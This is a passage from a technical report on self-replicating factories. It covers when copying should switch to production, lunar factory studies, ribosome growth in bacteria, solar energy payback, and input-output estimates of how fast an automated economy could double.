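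A factory that avoids scarce elements needs to dig much less soil. The NASA seed processes about 40 tons of soil per ton of machinery, whereas Lackner and Wendt's colony would process little more than it used. But the colony's ovens have to reach up to 2,300 °C. Lackner and Wendt acknowledged that hydrogen would very likely leak at 1,800 °C, and in air it could explode. Other studies preferred the acid process, which works at lower temperatures, wastes less heat and leaves fewer impurities.

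The design is also far from complete. Lackner and Wendt looked for a fundamental obstacle and found none, but they did not draw up blueprints, list what the robots would be made of or show that the colony could make all its own parts.

A colony that starts on a football field and doubles every six months would need 32 doublings, or sixteen years, to cover North America. Bass writes that it could do this in ten years, but that allows only twenty doublings, enough to cover about 5,600 square kilometres. To cover the continent in ten years, the colony would have to double in less than four months.

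Whether it could double even in six months depends on its weight. Bass gives daytime sunlight as 300 to 1,000 watts per square metre. If sunlight averages 500 watts for twelve hours a day and the panels are 15 per cent efficient, as NASA assumed for its lunar cells, each square metre supplies 37.5 watts on average, or about 590 megajoules in six months. Lackner and Wendt probably assumed a similar output, since they expected a million square kilometres to generate 25 times the world's electricity.

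At the lunar seed's 540 megajoules per kilogram, 590 megajoules would build 1.1 kilograms of equipment. At 109 megajoules per kilogram, the figure for lunar aluminium, it would build 5.4 kilograms, or about 7.8 if every new panel started work at once. That mass has to include the panel, the track and a share of the robots and ovens for another square metre. At 20 kilograms per robot, the robots' share alone would be 2 kilograms, and an ordinary glass-covered solar panel weighs more than 10. To double in six months, the colony would therefore need much lighter panels or a way to make them with less energy. Doubling in three months would leave only half as much energy for each new square metre.

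## When to stop copying and start producing

Suppose the imaginary workshop, which weighs 60 tons and can make its own weight of anything in a year, gets an order for 600 tons of pumps. It could start at once and finish in ten years, or it could copy itself first and share the work. If nothing wears out and copies work only when complete, the choices are:

| Years spent copying | Workshops | Years spent on pumps | Total years |
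|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.25 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.63 | 4.63 |

Three years of copying is best. A fourth year would save only about seven months of pump-making. Each round of copying halves the remaining production time, so another round is worthwhile only if the existing workshops would take more than two replication times to finish the job.

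Making only equipment at first and only pumps later is always faster than making a constant mixture of the two. Suppose new equipment starts work immediately. Using a ton of output for equipment means making a ton fewer pumps today, but that equipment then makes a ton of pumps every year. If more than a year of work remains, it will make more pumps than the workshop gave up. That is true of every ton the workshop produces that day, so all of its output should go into equipment. With less than a year left, the equipment can't make up the loss, so all output should go into pumps. The best replication fraction is therefore 1 until a year before the end and 0 after that.

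Wear has little effect on when the workshop should switch from copying to producing. If a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the switch should come about three weeks earlier. After the switch, the workshop in this simple model also stops replacing worn machines, because a replacement would not have time to produce as much as the workshop gave up to build it.

### Hall's rule

Hall worked out the general rule for machines that copy themselves in steps. Let s be the size of one replicator and S the size of the job, both measured by the work needed to build them. After k generations there are 2^k replicators, so the total time in generations is

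T = k + (S/s) / 2^k

The first term is the time spent copying and the second is the time spent on the job. T is smallest when adding a little to k lengthens the first term by exactly as much as it shortens the second:

1 = ln 2 × (S/s) / 2^k, or 2^k × s = ln 2 × S

Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the replicators should switch to production when their combined size reaches 69 per cent of the job. The job then takes 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, generations, whatever its size. For the pumps, the switch should come at 416 tons of workshops, which is almost seven workshops. The number of workshops can only be four or eight, so Hall advises calculating T for the whole number of generations on either side.

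If every part starts work as soon as it is ready, e^t replaces 2^k, where t is the time spent copying, measured in replication times. The switch from copying to producing then comes when the replicators are as large as the whole job, and the job takes exactly one replication time from that point.

Hall applied the rule to the simple molecular arm from the previous section, where the job was to build the complex system, which is 200,000 times the arm's size. The rule gives 17 generations of copying. These take 472 hours and produce 131,072 arms, which build the complex system in another 42 hours. The whole job takes three weeks, while one arm working alone would need more than 600 years.

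Freitas's interstellar probe spends 500 years growing and 500 building a starship. This is far from the optimum, because its replication time is only about 75 years. If a larger factory could build the starship proportionally faster, another 142 years of growth would cut the construction to 75 years. The mission would take about 720 years instead of 1,000.

The rule assumes that a replicator makes products as fast as it makes copies. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (Jensen, 2023) extends it to machines that do the two at different speeds. If the workshop made pumps half as fast as it made its own equipment, an order for 600 tons would count as 1,200 tons. The workshop would need one more round of copying, and the final phase would still last about 1.44 generations.

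### A million tons of solar cells

The Woods Hole group considered a much larger job, making a million tons of solar cells. It expected this to take 6,000 years without copying and less than 20 with it. According to Freitas and Merkle, the cells were for satellites with a total capacity of 500 gigawatts, and the group estimated the initial investment at $1 billion.

Suppose that a 100-ton factory can either copy itself or make 100 tons of cells in a year. For a job 10,000 times the size of the seed, the rule is to switch to production at 6,931 factories, between the twelfth and thirteenth rounds of copying. The table shows the times for several switching points. The last column assumes that imported parts make up 4 per cent of each copy, as in the earlier example.

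| Rounds of copying | Factories | Machinery (tons) | Years to finish | Imported parts (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102,400 | 19.8 | 4,100 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 204,800 | 15.9 | 8,200 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 409,600 | 14.4 | 16,400 |
| 13 | 8,192 | 819,200 | 14.2 | 32,800 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 1.6 million | 14.6 | 65,500 |

Thirteen rounds of copying are fastest, taking about 14 generations in all, but they leave the Moon with almost as much machinery as solar cells. Stopping after eleven rounds takes only 1.7 years longer and needs a quarter of the machinery and imported parts. The rule minimises only time, so stopping a round or two early is better where imports are expensive.

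The group's figure of 6,000 years implies a plant that makes about 167 tons of cells a year. If that plant also needed a year to copy itself, the job would take 13.5 years. The claim of "less than 20" years would hold for any replication time up to about a year and a half. It would not hold for the factory NASA designed the following year, which is idle at night and would take 28 calendar years to do 14 years of work.

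Errors in the size of the job affect the schedule much less than errors in the replication time. A million tons for 500 gigawatts is 2 kilograms per kilowatt, but the NASA team allowed 8 kilograms per kilowatt for the panels on its seed's roof. At that weight the job would be four times as large but would take only two more rounds of copying, while doubling the replication time would double the whole schedule.

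### A switch compared with a constant share

The growth equation shows how much time the switch saves. This calculation assumes a = 1, no wear and new equipment that starts work immediately. If the factory always spends the same share f of its output on itself, then after t years it has made ((1 − f)/f) × (e^(ft) − 1) times the seed's mass in products. The Woods Hole job is finished when this multiple reaches 10,000.

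| Strategy | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| Copy only, then switch to products | 10.2 |
| Constant 91 per cent (the best constant share) | 12.7 |
| Constant 50 per cent | 18.4 |
| Constant 10 per cent | 70 |
| No copying | 10,000 |

With the switch, the factory copies itself for 9.2 years and then makes the entire million tons in the next year. If it always spends half its output on copying, it makes cells from the first day but grows more slowly, so it finishes eight years later.

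The switch does not have to be timed exactly. Switching a year too early adds almost nine months to the job, while switching a year too late adds four to five months. If machinery is cheap, a manager who is unsure how large the job will be should therefore lean towards copying for longer.

### Three copies per factory

Instead of using this rule, the NASA team had each factory make three copies and then only products. *Feasibility* describes two such plans for von Tiesenhausen's factories. In the first, a factory builds its three copies simultaneously. The first factory builds three, those build nine, and the nine build 27, for a total of 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 factories, all of which then make products.

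In the second plan, each factory builds three copies, one per cycle, starting as soon as it is complete. Darbro and von Tiesenhausen show that the number of new factories in any cycle is the sum of the numbers in the previous three cycles. Starting with the original factory, the sequence is 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149, for a total of 326 factories after nine cycles.

If a factory's building capacity is fixed, building three copies at once takes as long as building them one after another, so the three generations of the first plan take about nine cycles, the same as the second plan. The second plan ends with eight times as many factories because its first copy starts work after one cycle instead of three.

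Of the 326 factories, only the 52 that were complete by the sixth cycle have built all three of their copies and started making products. The other 274, or 84 per cent, are still copying. Each adds one factory in the tenth cycle, so the network also grows by 84 per cent. Every factory switches from all copying to none, but the network's replication fraction stays near 84 per cent until somebody orders all the factories to stop copying.

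The same recurrence gives the results for other limits:

| Copies allowed per factory | Factories after nine cycles | Share still copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 143 | 62% |
| 3 | 326 | 84% |
| 4 | 432 | 93% |
| No limit | 512 | 100% |

Darbro and von Tiesenhausen limit the number of copies mainly because they expect defects to become more likely each time a factory copies itself. They also consider limiting the number of generations, because the earliest branches would otherwise contain factories many generations removed from the first. With at most three copies per factory and three generations after the first, sequential copying also stops at 40 factories. They see little support for simultaneous copying because it requires large flows of material and complicated programming.

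If each factory builds a batch of copies and then stops copying, growth is fastest with three copies per batch. Freitas and Merkle derived this for a molecular machine that is destroyed when its offspring are complete, but a factory that stops copying affects growth in the same way. With D copies per batch, the number of factories able to copy grows by a factor of D^(1/D) in the time it takes to build one copy. This factor is 1.44 for three copies and 1.41 for two or four.

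Limiting each factory to three copies, made one after another, adds little time. With one-year cycles and all factories switching to production after 14 years, they would finish the Woods Hole job in 15.3 years instead of 14.2. If each factory instead switched only after its third copy, the job would take 17.3 years.

### What moves the switch

So far, the only aim has been to finish one job of known size as soon as possible. Customers who need something sooner can slow growth a great deal, especially at the start, because each ton taken on the first day means 10,000 fewer tons of machinery by the time of the switch. If they take 50 tons a year from the first day, half of what the 100-ton seed can make, the factory has only half as much left to grow with. With continuous growth, this delays the million tons by about eight months. If the same deliveries start a year later, the delay is only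 about two and a half months.

The time lost to retooling is a reason to switch from copying to producing only once. According to *Feasibility*, the lunar factory could grow and make products in sequence, in cycles or simultaneously, but a sequence is preferable if changing over means rearranging large parts of the factory. A three-month shutdown adds three months to the schedule whenever it happens, so it does not change the best time for a single switch. A factory that alternated between copying and producing would lose three months at every changeover.

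When demand is uncertain, the NASA team suggested growing until capacity matches current demand, reconfiguring for production, and growing again when demand rises. The chance of further orders is also a reason to switch later, because the machinery is still useful after the first job. If a ton of leftover machinery is worth half a ton of product, the workshop should switch half a year before the end rather than a full year. A factory that has to supply customers indefinitely must keep its replication fraction at or above the break-even share.

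A limited supply of imported parts can end copying long before the switching rule would. Jensen plans to send an 8.6-ton probe to an asteroid with four six-legged robots, called spiders, and enough electronics to build 3,000 more. In one calculation, the spiders build 27 million metres of trusses for a space station. A spider can copy itself in 120 hours and needs about six hours to build each metre of truss. Under the switching rule, the spiders would keep copying until there were nearly a million of them, but the calculation allows only 1,000.

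Jensen proposes having the spiders build simpler machines out of local material. One spider would need 10,550 hours to build a truss-building machine, but the machine works 40 times as fast as a spider. Making the trusses would take 1,000 spiders 19 years on their own, or 1.6 years if they first built 604 of these machines. They would spend about nine months building the machines, and the trusses would then take another nine. The time typically divides evenly like this when tools can't copy themselves. Each additional tool takes as long to build as the last one but saves less time, so the job finishes soonest when about half the time goes to making tools.

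The trusses are a small part of the work. In Jensen's simulation of the whole project, which includes mining and transport, almost 3,000 spiders and 23,500 other pieces of equipment take 12 years to build the station's framework. These times come from engineering estimates, and most of the equipment exists only as rough designs.

Better designs are another reason to stop copying early. Hall applies the switching rule by treating construction of the next type of machine as the job. Suppose each design takes 5.8 times as much work to build as the last but copies itself in half the time. Since 69 per cent of 5.8 is 4, a machine of each design should copy itself for two generations, and the resulting four machines should then build one of the next design. Starting with the simple molecular arm, the first step takes about 100 hours, the second 50 and the third 25. The total can't exceed about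 200 hours, however many designs there are. But all the designs have to be ready almost from the start, so in practice progress would depend on how quickly people could design the machines.

### Is it worth the wait?

A factory that starts by only copying itself earns nothing until it switches to making products. Freitas and Merkle therefore doubted that anyone would pay skilled operators for the 2 to 20 years that millionfold growth would take and end up with a nearly obsolete factory. Venture capitalists usually want their money back in three to five years, and income that arrives later is worth less today.

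Ellery uses net present value, a standard cost-benefit method, and reaches the opposite conclusion. The method divides income expected in i years by (1 + r)^i, where r is the discount rate. Ellery gives 10 per cent a year as a benchmark. An ordinary factory has a fixed capacity, so each later year's income is worth less today, but a self-replicating factory can grow faster than the discount rate.

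Ellery has the stronger argument on discounting. If capacity doubles every year, a 10 per cent discount rate reduces the yearly gain from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.82. After 20 years, a millionfold increase is still worth 156,000 times the original capacity. Waiting to produce loses money only if capacity takes more than about 7.3 years to double, or 2.6 years for an investor who wants a 30 per cent annual return. Freitas and Merkle consider only replication times shorter than that, and a factory at the fast end of their range would finish growing within the venture capitalists' three to five years.

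But Ellery's count of machines doesn't measure what investors would earn. If the price of the product halved each time output doubled, income would not grow. The count is also too high, because it adds up the populations of successive generations and so recounts the surviving machines each time. If each machine makes two copies per generation, thirteen generations give about 1.6 million machines, rather than the more than 2 million Ellery counts.

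Investors also have to wait before the growth phase begins. Ellery expects a prototype to take six years and $12 million to $15 million, and a version for the Moon to take another two to three years. The factory isn't multiplying during this time, but the investors' required return is compounding. At 30 per cent a year, it comes to almost fourteen times their money over ten years. Ellery reports failing to attract investment because the work was too far from the market, and expected to depend on government money.

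The objection about old machinery is weak, because in a factory that doubles every year, half the equipment is less than a year old and the 20-year-old seed is a millionth of the total. The design could be 20 years old, but *Replicating Systems Concepts*, the introduction to the NASA team's chapter, allows for improved copies. Ellery expects owners to send new designs to old machines, which would build the upgraded versions at no further capital cost. That seems too optimistic, since a better furnace may need a material or a tool that the old factory can't make. Still, an owner would not have to copy the original design unchanged for 20 years.

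The remaining expense is the operators' wages, which are lower than twenty years of growth might suggest because most of the factories exist for only a small part of that time. If each factory needs its own crew and the number of factories doubles every year, wages for the whole growth phase equal about one year's wages for the final workforce, whether growth takes 10 doublings or 20. For the Woods Hole job, suppose each factory has ten operators who cost $100,000 a year each. Thirteen years of copying would cost $8.2 billion in wages, and making the cells would cost another $10 billion. Finding the operators could be harder than paying them, because the owner would need almost 82,000 by the end and would have to hire half of them in the last year.

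Machines that ran themselves would remove both problems, and waiting would then appear to cost little. The Woods Hole group's $1 billion would earn 10 per cent a year over 14.2 years if the cells brought in $3.9 billion, which is less than a cent per watt. A return of 30 per cent a year would require only about 8 cents per watt. These figures leave out the costs of development, launching the cells from the Moon and, above all, imported parts. Delivering the 32,800 tons of parts for thirteen rounds of copying would cost roughly $200 billion to $310 billion at the landing costs Metzger and colleagues expected from newer rockets. Stopping after eleven rounds would cut that to between $49 billion and $79 billion.

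## Replication shares measured in cells and working industries

No complete self-replicating factory exists, but some working systems copy part or all of themselves, and researchers have measured how fast they do it or what share of their output goes to copying. The most complete example is a bacterium.

### Ribosomes that make ribosomes

The bacterium *E. coli* takes in sugar, salts and water, builds a second set of everything it contains, and divides. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) matches the cell's parts to von Neumann's design. DNA is the instruction tape, and dedicated enzymes copy it. Ribosomes do most of the work of following the instructions, linking amino acids into proteins.

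Ribosomes make all of the cell's protein, including their own, but a ribosome can't copy itself alone because about two thirds of its mass is RNA, which RNA polymerase makes. Ribosomes in turn make the polymerase. A growing *E. coli* cell has 20,000 to 27,000 ribosomes, according to *The selfish ribosome*, and making them takes more energy than anything else the cell does. A cell that doubles in an hour has to finish between five and eight ribosomes every second.

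A bacterium makes no products for others, so its replication fraction is close to 100 per cent. Biologists measure a share within that fraction, which is how much of the cell's protein is in ribosomes rather than in enzymes, membranes and other parts. The equivalent in the imaginary workshop would be the share of machine time spent making lathes rather than furnaces and sheds.

This share determines how fast the cell grows. Suppose a ribosome takes a time τ to make as much protein as it contains. If ribosomes hold a share φ of the cell's protein, and idle ribosomes hold φ₀, the growth rate is

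λ = (φ − φ₀) / τ

The cell's growth equation has the same form as the factory's, with φ in place of the replication fraction and 1/τ in place of yearly output. The cell grows only if φ is above φ₀, which corresponds to the factory's break-even share. In the cell, however, the loss comes from idle machines rather than worn ones.

If τ and φ₀ stay constant, ribosomal share plotted against growth rate should form a straight line. Jun and colleagues report that it does for *E. coli* on foods that let it double in less than about 90 minutes. Mutants with slow ribosomes are a good test of the explanation. They need a larger ribosomal share to grow at the same rate, so their line is steeper, and its slope agrees with the speed of their ribosomes measured in a test tube.

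In *An optimal regulation of fluxes dictates microbial growth*, Chure, Cremer and Bitbol (2023) collected 26 studies of *E. coli* from 55 years and found their measurements of ribosomal share against growth rate highly consistent. Researchers often estimated the ribosomal share from the cell's RNA, but Meghrazi and Otto (2026) note in *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost* that direct measurements of protein have since confirmed the linear pattern. Yeast follows a similar line. *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling* reports that the ribosomal share in yeast rises from about 8 per cent in the slowest-growing cells to about 30 per cent in fast-growing ones. The slope implies that yeast ribosomes take about half an hour to make their own protein.

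The linear relation between ribosomal share and growth rate does not hold when growth is slow. Cells then have more ribosomes than it predicts, and each ribosome works more slowly. Its speed falls to about half the maximum as growth approaches zero. An estimate based only on the ribosomal share would therefore overstate how fast such a cell could grow.

### Too many ribosomes

Increasing the ribosomal share doesn't always speed growth, because ribosomes need amino acids and other proteins have to supply them. If a cell makes too many ribosomes, they run short of amino acids and slow down. Chure and colleagues compared three strategies: keeping the ribosomal share fixed, keeping the ribosomes running near full speed, and adjusting the share to give the fastest growth on the available food. In the data, both the share and the ribosomes' speed change with the growth rate, which rules out the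 first two strategies and fits the third.

A high share can accompany slow growth. When an antibiotic disables some of *E. coli*'s ribosomes, the cell makes more to compensate, so its ribosomal share rises while its growth rate falls.

Companies use bacteria to make proteins that are of no use to the cell, much as a factory makes goods for customers, and this slows the cell's growth. In the model that Jun and colleagues describe, *E. coli* can shift about 45 per cent of its protein between ribosomes and the enzymes that supply them, and a useless protein takes up part of that 45 per cent. If the useless protein makes up 9 per cent of all the cell's protein, growth falls by a fifth. At 45 per cent, growth would stop, even though more than half of the cell's protein would still be its own. As in the workshop, the percentage loss of growth is larger than the share of output that goes to customers.

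### A copy in six minutes

The proteins in an *E. coli* ribosome contain about 7,400 amino acids, and a ribosome adds about 21 amino acids a second. In *Costs of ribosomal RNA stabilization affect ribosome composition at maximum growth rate*, Széliová, Müller and Zanghellini (2024) explain that a ribosome therefore needs about six minutes to make its own protein, and they treat this as the lower limit on the cell's doubling time.

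The limit would be nearer four minutes if the ribosomes shared the work. A ribosome contains 55 proteins, and each takes about six seconds to make. Many ribosomes working together could finish new ones continuously, and each new one could start making proteins at once. The doubling time would then be 0.69 of the copying time, as in the workshop that uses each part of its copy as soon as it is ready.

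New ribosomes also need time to assemble. Pugatch (2018), in *Ribosome self-assembly leads to overlapping reproduction cycles and increases growth rate*, points out that existing ribosomes start on the next batch of protein straight away, while the new ones are still assembling. Suppose making the protein takes six minutes and assembly takes two. The number of ribosomes then doubles in just under seven minutes, instead of the eight it would take if every ribosome waited for assembly to finish.

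Real *E. coli* takes about 20 minutes to double even in good conditions, mainly because its ribosomes have to make the cell's other proteins too. With a doubling time of 21 minutes and a τ of six minutes, the growth equation implies that working ribosomes make up about 19 per cent of the cell's protein. Széliová and colleagues say 15 to 20 per cent of all ribosomes are inactive, so the total share would be about 23 or 24 per cent. Some bacteria come closer to the limit. According to *Evolution of Translational Machinery in Fast- and Slow-Growing Bacteria*, *Vibrio natriegens* can divide in less than ten minutes, while the tuberculosis bacterium takes 20 to 30 hours.

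Abner, Šverns and colleagues (2023), in *Self-reproduction and doubling time limits of different cellular subsystems*, calculated how the limit changes as a simplified cell makes more of its own components:

| What the model cell makes | Minimum doubling time |
|---|---|
| Ribosomal protein only | 6 minutes |
| The same, plus amino acids and the enzymes that make them | 16 minutes |
| The same, plus RNA and its building blocks | 19 minutes |
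| The same, plus a membrane, membrane proteins and basic metabolism | 41 minutes |
| The same, plus DNA | 41 minutes |
| A complete model cell that imports its building blocks | 16 minutes |

These results are calculated from molecular properties of real cells, and they show how much closure slows copying. A complete model cell that lives on little more than sugar takes two and a half times as long to copy itself as one that gets its amino acids and other building blocks from its surroundings. The second cell's minimum copying time of 16 minutes is reasonably close to the 21 minutes that researchers have measured in rich broth, given that the model leaves out every component not directly needed for copying.

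Doubling time in these models depends more on the number of kinds of component than on the total number. A cell with ten thousand ribosomes can double as fast as one with a single ribosome if its other machinery grows in proportion. Surface area is an exception, because growth in the larger models reaches its limit when proteins that import food and generate energy cover the entire membrane. The NASA seed had a similar constraint, since its solar roof determined how wide it had to be.

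### Keeping every production line busy

A cell has many jobs to do, and some can't start until others finish. *Catalytic Buffering for Optimal Scheduling of Self-Replication* (Pugatch, 2014) treats this as a factory scheduling problem. The model cell has three main production lines, which make raw materials, machinery and DNA. If these take 15, 18 and 21 minutes and can all start together, the cell is ready to divide after 21 minutes, instead of the 54 it would take to run them one after another.

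To start all its lines together, the cell needs a stock of finished machines and intermediate materials large enough for each line to begin without waiting for the others. With that stock, it doesn't need a detailed timetable. Each machine can take any available job, and the cell will still finish in the shortest possible time as long as no machine stands idle while there is work it could do.

Simple feedback can also keep the lines in balance. When *E. coli* has more ribosomal protein than RNA to attach it to, the spare protein binds to its own messenger RNA and stops further production. A factory could do the same by halting a machine whenever its bin of finished parts was full. But these stocks add to what a self-replicating factory has to make, because each copy needs its own.

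Pugatch tested the model on about 80,000 divisions of *E. coli* in rich broth, with an average doubling time of 21 minutes. The spread of doubling times around the average has the shape the model predicts. This is only moderate evidence that the cells schedule their work optimally. Pugatch fitted the centre and width of the curve to the data, so the model predicted only its shape, and a different model might produce a similar one. A stronger test, which Pugatch suggests, would be whether mutants with poorly coordinated production depart from the curve.

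### Solar panels that power solar factories

The solar industry copies much less of itself than a bacterium does. Panels can supply the energy to make more panels, but the factories, raw materials and workers come from outside. Researchers can still calculate a replication fraction for energy.

A panel's energy payback time, T, is the time it takes to generate as much energy as went into making and installing it. Suppose the industry's panels generate one unit of energy a year. Making that many panels again would take T units. If the industry grows at a rate r, it adds a fraction r of its existing panels each year, which takes r × T units. The share of its output that growth absorbs is therefore

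share = r × T

When r equals 1/T, the limit in Binder's solar panel example, growth uses all the energy the panels generate. An industry with a payback time of two years reaches that limit at 50 per cent growth a year. At 60 per cent, it would need 120 per cent of its own output and have to get the extra 20 per cent elsewhere. An isolated factory couldn't do that, but the solar industry can draw on coal and other power stations. Replacing old panels raises the share a little, to (r + d) × T, where d is the fraction that wears out each year. This is the factory's growth equation with 1/T as the yearly output.

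*Global solar photovoltaic industry is likely now a net energy producer* (Golden, 2013) describes a Stanford study by Michael Dale and Sally Benson. They found that about five years earlier the solar photovoltaic industry had used 75 per cent more energy than it produced, a share of 175 per cent. The industry probably moved into surplus in 2012, and they expected it to make up its accumulated energy deficit between 2015 and 2020.

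Carbajales-Dale, Barnhart and Benson (2014), in *Can we afford storage?*, divided the industry by technology. In 2012, growth used 20 to 150 per cent of each solar technology's output, compared with 5 to 10 per cent for onshore wind and 10 to 20 per cent for offshore wind. Wind turbines take less time to generate the energy used to make them, and the wind industry was also growing more slowly. Making one type of thin-film panel used more energy than the installed panels generated, mainly because capacity was more than doubling each year. A high share therefore partly reflected fast growth as well as inefficient manufacture.

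These shares are calculated from other figures, not measured directly. The growth rates and electricity output come from industry data, but the energy needed to make a panel comes from studies that add up estimates for each stage of production, and those estimates vary widely.

Payback times have since fallen. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives about one year, depending on location, for systems that last about 20 years. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) reports the range from an earlier edition, for the same Chinese-made panel on roofs in different countries. The table uses these payback times and leaves out replacements:

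| Location | Payback time | Shortest doubling time on its own energy | Share absorbed at 30 per cent growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (2021) | 0.44 years | 3.7 months | 13% |
| Typical (2026) | about 1 year | 8 months | 30% |
| Canada (2021) | 1.42 years | 12 months | 43% |

So the same panel could support growth more than three times as fast in India as in Canada. The doubling times assume that all the energy goes into making new panels and that the new panels start generating power immediately.

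They also leave out storage, which an industry running only on sunlight would need at night. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (2026) notes that standard guidelines exclude storage, backup power and most grid equipment from a panel's energy input. Based on figures from Carbajales-Dale and colleagues, batteries holding a day's average output would add about 0.35 kilowatt-hours per watt of panels, or roughly four months of generation. That would raise a one-year payback time to 1.35 years, and the share absorbed at 30 per cent growth from 30 to about 40 per cent. Batteries may take less energy to make now, but this calculation also ignores the energy they lose and the need to replace them. Three days of battery storage would have raised the share for offshore wind from 10–20 per cent to 40–60 per cent.

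Growth could absorb a very different share of income than of energy. In the Stanford study, installation, wiring, permits and other items outside the solar cells accounted for a third of a system's cost, but only 13 per cent of the energy needed to build and install it.

### Robots that build robots

Robot manufacture seems closer to a self-replicating factory, because the product can work on the production line. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, wrote that factories where robots construct other robots had never existed outside fiction. That is fair if the robots must do all the work, but a plant can use its own robots for some of the assembly and still be far from copying itself.

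Suppose a plant has 500 robots on its production lines and makes 10,000 robots a year. Each robot on the line appears to produce 20 more in a year, or one every 18 days. But the plant buys its motors, gearboxes, chips and castings. If its own robots do only 5 per cent of the machine work that goes into a finished robot, and suppliers' machines do the rest at the same output per machine, the whole chain needs 10,000 machines to make 10,000 robots a year. Copying the chain then takes a year rather than 18 days.

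Even the one-year estimate is right only if the suppliers' machines are as easy to make as robots. If the average machine in the chain, with its share of the buildings, takes four times as much work as a robot, a full copy takes four years. The original ratio measures how quickly robots can assemble parts made by others.

The ratio also doesn't give the plant's replication fraction. If the plant keeps 50 of the 10,000 robots it makes each year and sells the rest, the fraction is half a per cent, counted in robots. If a tenth of the 500 robots on its lines wear out each year, the 50 it keeps only replace the worn-out ones, and the plant doesn't grow even though its apparent copying time is 18 days.

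### Machines in the laboratory

Laboratory demonstrations have the same limitation, usually more severely. Freitas and Merkle found in 2004 that small devices able to assemble copies of themselves from a few simple parts had proved remarkably easy to build, but very few larger replicators worked. They cite an estimate that von Neumann's kinematic machine would have needed at least 32,000 parts and 150,000 bits of instructions. Demonstrations avoid most of this complexity by starting with parts that are already complicated.

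Suthakorn and Chirikjian's LEGO robot only joins ready-made bricks, motors and electronics, so its copying time is an assembly time and belongs with Phase A of the NASA programme.

A 3D printer that prints some of its own parts goes further than a machine that joins finished pieces, because it shapes raw plastic. It still needs motors, electronics and metal parts from elsewhere, and usually a person to assemble the copy. If it prints 3 kilograms of a 10-kilogram printer in 60 hours, its closure by mass is 30 per cent, but the 60 hours covers only that 30 per cent. The time for a complete copy would depend mostly on the machines that make the other 7 kilograms.

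Chemists trying to build cells from scratch start with much simpler materials, but as of 2021, according to Gershenson and Čejková, nobody had demonstrated an artificial cell that could produce and maintain itself.

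## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

Fully copying a robot plant means copying its suppliers too, and their suppliers. Steel mills need ore, mines need trucks, and truck makers need steel, so an estimate of how long a whole economy takes to copy itself has to account for these circular purchases.

The economist Wassily Leontief developed a way to do this in the 1930s, called the input-output table. It lists what every industry buys from every other, such as the electricity used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. Binder explains that the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables, most recently for 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

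### An economy of steel and machines

Suppose an economy consists only of steel mills and machine shops, and robots, which count as machines, do all the work. Making a ton of machines uses up 1.25 tons of steel. A steel mill needs 0.8 tons of machines to make a ton of steel a year, and a machine shop needs one ton of machines to make a ton of machines a year. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

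| Tons | Steel mills | Machine shops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in place | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Steel made in a year | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Steel used up in a year | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines made in a year | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Machines needed as replacements | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Machines left for growth | 32 | 32 | 64 |

The economy adds 64 tons of machines a year to the 160 it has, so it grows at a rate of 0.40 a year and doubles in 1.7 years. Half the new machines have to go to the mills, or the machine shops would run out of steel. If the shops could keep all the new machines, they would grow at a rate of 0.90 a year after wear, because they make their own weight in machines each year.

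Growth also depends on how the machines are divided between the mills and the machine shops. If the mills had 40 of the 160 tons and the shops had 120, the mills would make 50 tons of steel, enough for only 40 tons of new machines. Two thirds of the shops' capacity would stand idle, and the economy would grow by 15 per cent that year instead of 40.

### The von Neumann growth rate

The same bookkeeping works for any number of industries. Let x be the list of what each industry makes in a year. If nobody consumes anything, this output has to cover running inputs, wear and growth:

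x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

The table A gives the running inputs for each unit of output, such as 1.25 tons of steel per ton of machines. K gives the equipment that must be in place for each unit of yearly output, and D the part of that equipment that wears out in a year. The last term is the new equipment needed if every industry is to grow at the rate g. (With a single industry and no running inputs, this is the factory's growth equation with f = 1.)

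For the steel and machine economy, the balance has two lines:

steel = 1.25 × machines

machines = (0.1 + g) × (0.8 × steel + machines)

Putting the first line into the second gives 1 = (0.1 + g) × 2, so g is 0.40, as in the table.

Substitution becomes hopeless with hundreds of industries, but a computer can solve the balance in a rearranged form:

(I − A − D)⁻¹·K·x = (1/g)·x

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The left side is the output needed to build all of the economy's equipment again, including the steel used up and the machines worn out in the process. In the example, that is 250 tons of steel and 200 tons of machines, or 2.5 times what each industry makes in a year. A complete copy therefore takes 2.5 years of present output, and the growth rate is 1/2.5, or 0.40 per year.

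When a calculation multiplies every item in a list by the same number, mathematicians call the list an eigenvector and the number its eigenvalue. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that only one mix of industries in which every industry has positive output is an eigenvector. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can keep expanding, and the rate is now named after him. An economy that starts with the wrong mix can approach this rate only after it builds up the industries it is short of.

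The calculation handles construction lags much as it did for a single factory. It multiplies the entry in K for equipment with a lag of L years by exp(gL) and solves for g by repeated substitution.

### Binder's calculation for the United States

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applied this method to American industry. The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder used the 398 for which the table of products matches the table of industries. Binder assumed that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, except that robots and computers replace the workers, and so added two industries, one making robots and one running data centres. Binder also counted roads, water systems and public power stations as equipment, which raised the country's stock from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

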